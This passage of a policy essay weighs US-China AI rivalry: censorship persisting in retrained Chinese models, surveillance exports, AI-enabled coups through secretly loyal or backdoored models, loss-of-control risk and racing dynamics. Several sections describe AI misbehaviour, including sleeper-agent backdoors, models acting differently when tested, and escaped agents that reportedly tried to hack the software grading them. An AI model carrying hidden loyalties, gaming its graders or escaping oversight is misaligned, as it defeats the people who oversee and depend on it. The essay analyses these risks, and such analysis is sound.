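Anyone who downloads a model can try to retrain it to remove its political bias. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1. Perplexity's staff identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained the model on factual answers. Perplexity reported that the new model answered the sensitive questions and was about as good at mathematics and reasoning as the original.

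Retraining doesn't always fully remove the original behaviour. Researchers at Northeastern University later found that a compressed version of Perplexity's model again refused to answer some questions, in line with the Party's position. Ozerov found that modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models leaned less towards China, but that the original lean sometimes came back.

Tests conflict on whether a model trained on a Chinese model's outputs, a method called distillation, inherits its censorship. The American company CTGT trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and tested both with 152 pairs of questions. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's described "internment-type facilities". But Aleph Alpha found that 17% of an Nvidia model's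 answers followed the Chinese Communist Party line. Aleph Alpha attributes this to the model's training data, in which about 3,500 of the 9.3 million examples came from DeepSeek and Qwen.

The two results may be compatible. CTGT wanted a model for financial work, so its training examples probably contained little politics. A few thousand examples could be enough to pass on a model's politics if some of them were about politics. Neither company has shown this, and Nvidia's model may have picked up the Party line from ordinary web text, as Waight and colleagues would predict. If CTGT's result holds more widely, an American company could learn a lot from a Chinese model without copying its politics, provided it chose the training examples carefully and checked the result.

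### The House chairmen's warning

The Republican chairmen of two House committees were much more worried in a report they published in November 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), writing with the committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that a company that adopts a model also brings in the "priorities, assumptions, and choices" of the people who trained it. Developers can adapt and rename a model until customers no longer know where it came from. The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's cheap network equipment, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

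American companies already use Chinese models a great deal. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that customised Qwen models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks one of them would take six months to replace. Neither company paid the Chinese developers, and Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States.

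These uses give the Party few chances to persuade anyone, since a guest who wants a refund is unlikely to ask about Taiwan. But political subjects can also affect a model's work on unrelated tasks. CEIAS cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Mentioning a sensitive subject, such as by saying the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to half. This may be an accidental effect of political training rather than sabotage. Either way, a company that tested the model only on ordinary coding requests would miss the problem, which supports the committees' warning that standard evaluations may not be enough.

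Dependence on Chinese models is a separate risk from propaganda. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, but it could lose access to later versions. The committees note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees' 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work.

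Censorship puts off some customers more than others. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies compete well abroad despite it. IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026) reports the opposing argument that many governments and users distrust the models because of it. Censorship matters little to a programmer who wants cheap code and much more to a foreign ministry that wants a briefing on Myanmar.

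### Standards

The American government expects its influence to spread through the whole AI industry as well as its models. Trump's AI Action Plan claims that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* quotes this line approvingly. The paper comes from American Global Strategies, a consulting firm founded by Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien, and warns that China could soon sell developing countries a complete package of chips, data centres and models, binding them to "Chinese technical standards and governance norms".

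Technical standards and political norms don't necessarily spread together. American researchers with Pentagon funding designed the internet's basic protocols in the 1970s, which made it easier for American companies to sell equipment and services around the world. China adopted the same protocols and built the world's most elaborate system of online censorship on top of them.

Some standards are more political. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were drafting facial recognition standards at the UN's telecommunications agency, whose standards many poorer countries adopt as policy. A standard for police cameras can affect what they record about people and how easily officials can combine it with other data. The companies could propose these standards because they took part in the meetings and had products to sell. They didn't need the world's best AI models.

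### Who buys surveillance technology

Surveillance exports are the best evidence that a country's domestic use of AI affects other countries. Feldstein's 2019 index lists Chinese AI surveillance technology in 63 countries and American technology in 32. Beraja and colleagues counted 201 Chinese export deals for facial recognition and 128 American ones in their 2023 paper *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*.

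Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy this technology from China, especially in years of unrest. The economists found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States or in imports of other advanced technology from China. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions.

Anthropic goes further and says that Chinese exports have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. That is plausible, given that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan officials read the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. Huawei denied the report. But the trade figures can't show that the technology made any country less free, because a ruler who has already decided to crack down might buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year. Chinese companies also don't need an ideological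 motive to sell to him, since police contracts at home gave them products to export.

Democracies sell tools of repression too. The Israeli company NSO sold its Pegasus spyware to foreign governments with licences from Israel's defence ministry, and investigators found it on the phones of journalists and activists in several countries. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021. Pegasus isn't an AI model, but the case shows that, as the institutional view predicts, an elected government may allow the export of tools it would struggle to justify using on its own voters.

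### Countries that neither power consults

Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. In 2024, a UN advisory body looked at seven international AI governance initiatives and found that 118 countries, most of them in the developing world, belonged to none. An American lead wouldn't by itself give these countries more say, since their citizens can't vote in American elections.

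China has tried to benefit from this complaint by supporting a larger role for the UN. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with the United States voting against. But the panel can only advise, and China's own proposals wouldn't give other countries any control over Chinese companies.

Smaller countries can build their own models. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, stood out from all the others in Buyl and colleagues' comparison when it answered in French or Spanish. But it has only 7 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it is much less capable. A country that wants a model with its own values and nearly the best performance will usually have to retrain someone else's, and the strongest ones it can download are Chinese.

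## Whether a lead in AI would leave the leader's political system intact

Anthropic wants democracies to lead in AI so that their political systems can shape the rules for its use. This assumes the leading country will still be a democracy when its lead matters most, and that its government will still control its AI. Powerful AI could undermine both assumptions, and some policies that would lengthen the lead could increase that risk.

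Success abroad has changed a country's political system before. By about 140 BC the Roman Republic had no serious rival around the Mediterranean, but over the next century its soldiers came to depend on their generals for plunder and land. In 88 BC the consul Lucius Sulla lost the command of a profitable war in the east and marched his army on Rome to get it back. According to the historian Appian, nearly all his senior officers refused to go with him, but the soldiers went. About 60 years later Rome still dominated the Mediterranean, but an emperor ruled it. Historians disagree about how much of this change the conquests caused.

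### How a few people could take power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that, whereas Sulla needed several legions to seize Rome, a ruler with advanced AI might need almost no one's help to seize power, even in an established democracy.

At present a coup can fail because the people ordered to carry it out are reluctant, but robots would presumably follow their orders in full. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, 190 members got into the chamber and voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave way before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him the following April, it credited this outcome partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

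Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- Singular loyalty: a president or general replaces officials and soldiers with AI that obeys one person. Competition with a foreign rival could push an army to adopt such systems before it has proper safeguards.
- Secret loyalty: someone builds AI that passes every test but covertly serves them. The head of an AI company could have AI systems train their successors to be loyal in the same way, until the army buys one of them.
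- Exclusive access: a few people keep the most capable AI to themselves, and use it to plan strategy, find gaps in the constitution or hack into the army's robots.

A plotter wouldn't need the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out. The plotter could also have a huge staff of AIs. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and 10 billion copies of an AI as capable as a human expert. They expect the company's chips to perform about 10²³ operations a second, and they divide that by estimates for a human brain, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. This assumes the AI uses computing power as efficiently as a brain does.

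Some evidence suggests that secret loyalty is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. But switching behaviour based on a date is much simpler than pursuing a political plot for years without revealing it.

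Davidson and colleagues accept that all three routes need AI far beyond today's, and they don't estimate how many leaders would want to seize power. Their argument is still a reason against wanting a long lead, because they think the risk of a coup is much higher if one project is far ahead of the rest. Nobody outside that project would have AI good enough to detect a plot or resist one. A coup in the leading country would also be worse than one elsewhere, since the plotters might be able to dominate the rest of the world.

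Protecting a lead from Chinese spies means letting fewer people see the best models, which gives those people exclusive access. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Davidson and his co-authors would avoid centralising AI development in this way unless it were necessary to reduce some other risk.

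Supporters of a democratic lead can reply that a country that might become a dictatorship is still a safer leader than one that is already a dictatorship. This is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but a weaker reason to prefer a 24-month American lead to a seven-month one, if the longer lead makes a coup more likely.

### Safeguards against a coup

Most of the safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups* are meant to make a coup depend on many people's consent again. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. AI companies would train their models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. They would also share their best models with several independent bodies and secure their systems against senior executives as well as foreign hackers.

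Outside auditors would look for secret loyalties in the models, the training data and the code. An experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 suggests that they would need access to all three. The company trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, and the fourth team failed.

A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might first remove the safeguards against one. Davidson and his co-authors accept this weakness, but point out that a leader acting alone can't remove some safeguards, such as oversight by the legislature. They also think many people would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. They see the best chance of adopting safeguards now, while nobody knows who will control the most powerful AI and every politician and company therefore has a reason to want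 limits on the others.

### The power of AI companies

AI companies depend on their employees much as rulers depend on soldiers. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back in less than a week. Google's employees had opposed their company's leaders in 2018, when their protests helped end its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. If AI did most of the research, a chief executive would have fewer people to persuade, and fewer people would notice if a new model had been trained to serve him.

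A company has no army or police, and a government can arrest the company's executives or cut off its electricity. An executive who wanted to rule would therefore need to act in secret or have allies in government. A government could also use its power over companies to get models with fewer limits, as the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic suggests.

Companies already try to influence elections. Investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million in 2025 to a political fund that opposes strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports more regulation. Such spending can legally affect who sits in Congress. If the American lead made AI companies much richer, American policy on AI could come to reflect their interests more than voters' opinions, even if elections continued as normal.

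### AI that nobody controls

Everything so far assumes that AI does what somebody wants. If it doesn't, the beliefs of the government or company that built it matter much less.

Rendall and colleagues explain how control of AI could fail. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour that looks right, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour later. Models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. For most goals, having more resources would help an AI and being switched off would hinder it. An AI could therefore harm people without hostility towards them, much as someone building a reservoir might flood an anthill.

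Experts disagree about how likely AI is to take over. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. But an AI could seek some power without being able to take over.

The incidents of summer 2026 made the problem less hypothetical. Amodei describes OpenAI's escaped agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that tried to hack the software grading its work. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a guess, but he is right that the escaped agents did little damage partly because they weren't capable of more.

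These agents came from a company in a democracy, and American courts and elections did not stop them. Political systems could still affect the risk indirectly, through safety rules or a free press that reports accidents. But once people had lost control of the AI, American voters would have no more influence over it than Chinese citizens.

The builder's values might survive in an AI that escaped, just as DeepSeek's R1 went on censoring answers in copies that DeepSeek no longer controlled. But any values that survived would be those the training had actually instilled, which may be quite different from those the developers intended or their government professed.

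Rivals also share an interest in preventing loss of control, because no government gains when its enemy's AI escapes. Rendall and his co-authors compare this to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the coded locks that stop people from using nuclear weapons without permission. They think countries should share methods of controlling AI for the same reason. But a method that makes AI more obedient may also make it more useful to an army.

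### How a race could weaken safety

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. Countries want to win the race because they expect superintelligence to bring overwhelming power. But if it does, the loser has a reason to attack, AI that escapes control would be catastrophic, and whoever runs the winning project could overthrow their own democracy. A country that doubts superintelligence would be so powerful has less reason to fear these dangers, but also less reason to race.

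*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a simple model of how competition makes developers careless. Each of two teams chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1, and loses that much capability. The team with more remaining capability wins, and the chance that its AI is safe equals its level of caution. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe victory by its rival at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, each thinks a safe victory by its rival is as bad as a disaster.

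If both teams know how capable the other is, the leader can afford this much caution, up to a maximum of 1:

caution = lead ÷ enmity

Any more, and the other team would do better to cut corners and overtake it.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's caution | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

The model supports Anthropic in one respect, because a longer lead makes the leader safer. But halving the enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the lead, so someone who campaigns for a longer lead by describing a rival's victory as a catastrophe may undo some of the benefit. The percentages mean little, because in the model all caution slows a team down, while in practice some precautions also make a product more reliable.

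Racing can affect governments as well as companies. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that governments make a bad trade when they give up safety rules in the hope of getting ahead, because rivals catch up within months while the weaker rules remain. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws fits his description, since it cites a race with America's adversaries as part of its justification.

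It is hard to tell how much the race causes such decisions. Trump has opposed regulation in industries where China is no threat, so he might have opposed AI rules anyway. Talk of a race gives opponents of regulation a strong argument, but California and New York passed safety laws for frontier developers in 2025 despite warnings about China.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage quoted by Rendall and his co-authors, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors believe the story, but others may exaggerate the threat. Technology companies do much of the lobbying. China doesn't appear to be racing, but it might start if it believes that the United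 States is.

Something similar happened with missiles. In the late 1950s, American politicians and air force officers warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Their fear came partly from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. By 1961 American intelligence had found that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then built even more of its own.

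China has given Americans some cause for concern too. In 2017 its government set a goal of making the country a world centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Alibaba's chief executive has said his goal is superintelligence. But American companies would race each other even if China didn't exist. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers treated it as an emergency because it threatened their search business. Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that the story of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence is mostly American, but correcting it would remove only one of the reasons to hurry.

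The US government hasn't consistently acted as though it were in a race, either. Rendall and his co-authors point out that it allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, which it would be unlikely to do if it saw China as a rival in a contest for world domination.

### How much time a lead can buy

The main reply to these arguments is that only a country with a comfortable lead can afford to be careful. Aschenbrenner calls this the ability to "cash in" part of the lead. The arithmetic is simple if the rival keeps up its normal pace:

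remaining lead = original lead − delay

A leader that is seven months ahead can pause development for at most seven months to work on safety before its rival catches up. If it halves its pace instead, it can keep that up for 14 months, but the total delay is still seven months.

The limit would be looser if the rival relied on copying. Suppose half of China's progress depended on new American models. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would advance at half their usual speed and take 14 months to close a seven-month gap. Nobody knows the true share. Chinese companies could also keep learning from models already on sale, so the extra time might be small at first.

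A single company can slow down for much less time than its country can without losing its lead. If the second American company is one month behind the first, the first can stop for only a month before its rival catches up. The United States can use its seven-month lead to slow down only if all its leading companies do so together, and competition law makes it risky for them to agree on that without the government's help.

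Even the whole American lead might not allow enough time for safety work. In his September essay, Amodei writes that an extra "year or two" of this work could greatly reduce the risk. But he also wants democracies to slow down only by as much as they are ahead, which is three to seven months. They could take the extra year or two only if their lead were longer or Chinese companies slowed down as well. The export controls he supports are meant to lengthen the lead, but they could make a Chinese slowdown harder to negotiate.

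A lead also doesn't make the leader careful. Rendall and his co-authors object that Aschenbrenner simply assumed an American government with time to spare would want to use it for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. A 24-month lead would add no safety if the leading companies and their government used it to build superintelligence 24 months sooner than China.

### The September plan

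Amodei's plan, which he calls "pacing", wouldn't halt training or progress. It would make sure that companies took enough time to test their models and correct their faults. He says a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to misbehave in interesting ways, so researchers would have had little to study. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
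2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances without checks.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can find ways to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. This could help prevent coups as well as accidents, because evaluators who study how a company trains its models might notice someone planting a secret loyalty. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but American regulators had staff inside Lehman Brothers for months before it collapsed in September 2008. Evaluators would also need a way to stop a dangerous project, and a voluntary promise leaves the decision to stop with the company.

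The second step had support from people who could carry it out. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed Amodei's call, while policymakers were divided. Altman and Elon Musk were among those who asked the industry to slow down. Competitors rarely agree like this, but the agreement required little of them, since none had to stop anything until the others did.

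Critics attacked the plan from opposite directions. Leavy called it a gift to China, and Karpf questioned the motives of a company that wanted everyone to slow down while it was ahead. For people who think nobody can yet build superintelligence safely, the plan does far too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want an international ban. By their reasoning, seven more months of caution won't help if the problem takes decades to solve, and China's position in the race is irrelevant because everyone loses.

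The two sets of critics disagree more about how likely people are to lose control of AI than about China. If loss of control is unlikely, slowing down gives up an advantage for little gain in safety, and if it is very likely, a lead isn't worth having. Amodei's position makes the most sense if the likelihood is in between, because a year or so of work could then greatly reduce the risk.

Trump rejected the proposal within two days. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called those who wanted to slow down a negative force. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that his allies described the worries as overblown or self-serving. Garekar thought a divided Congress was unlikely to pass major legislation before a serious accident. The New York Times reported Trump's view that AI needed only a smart president to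 rein it in. That would leave the safety of AI to one person's judgement, and in a democracy the person in office changes every few years.

The companies that held the lead asked to give up some of it for safety, and their government declined to help. They can still take the first step alone, but the second is much harder without the government, and the third is impossible.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

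Trump has nevertheless discussed AI with Xi at several meetings. They met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The earlier meetings produced agreements to improve communication about AI risks and to extend a trade truce until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

In Washington, Trump and Xi set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The two governments would also speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. It could matter a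 great deal whether they count an escaped swarm of agents or only an attack that looks like an act of war.

Some people have compared the channel to the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. Less than two months after agreeing on the hotline, they signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests, so a small agreement can come before a larger one. But both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the two governments. A hotline also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

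White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Amodei's third step would need something close to global governance, because a government won't limit its own companies for long unless it can check that the other side is doing the same.

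In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is unclear how far beyond, since Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of major operations. A drone that chose its own target would break the first version of the rule but perhaps not the second.

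Even the stricter version of the rule might change little. A person probably approved the strike on the school in Minab. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each of a thousand targets is involved but has little control. The rule could do more to prevent a coup if it meant that a ruler always needed some officers to agree, but neither government has suggested that purpose.

The wider guardrails that Trump announced remain vague. He and Xi talked about superintelligence but did not agree on what it means, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). No public account of the talks mentions limits on training, inspections or a slower pace. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition.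 The US government had tightened its controls on chips three days before the meeting.

Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. These speeches are weak evidence that the one-party state is the more cautious of the two, because American companies are ahead and would have the most to give up under the restraint Xi calls for. A better test would be whether Xi accepted foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres, which Trump hasn't asked him to do.
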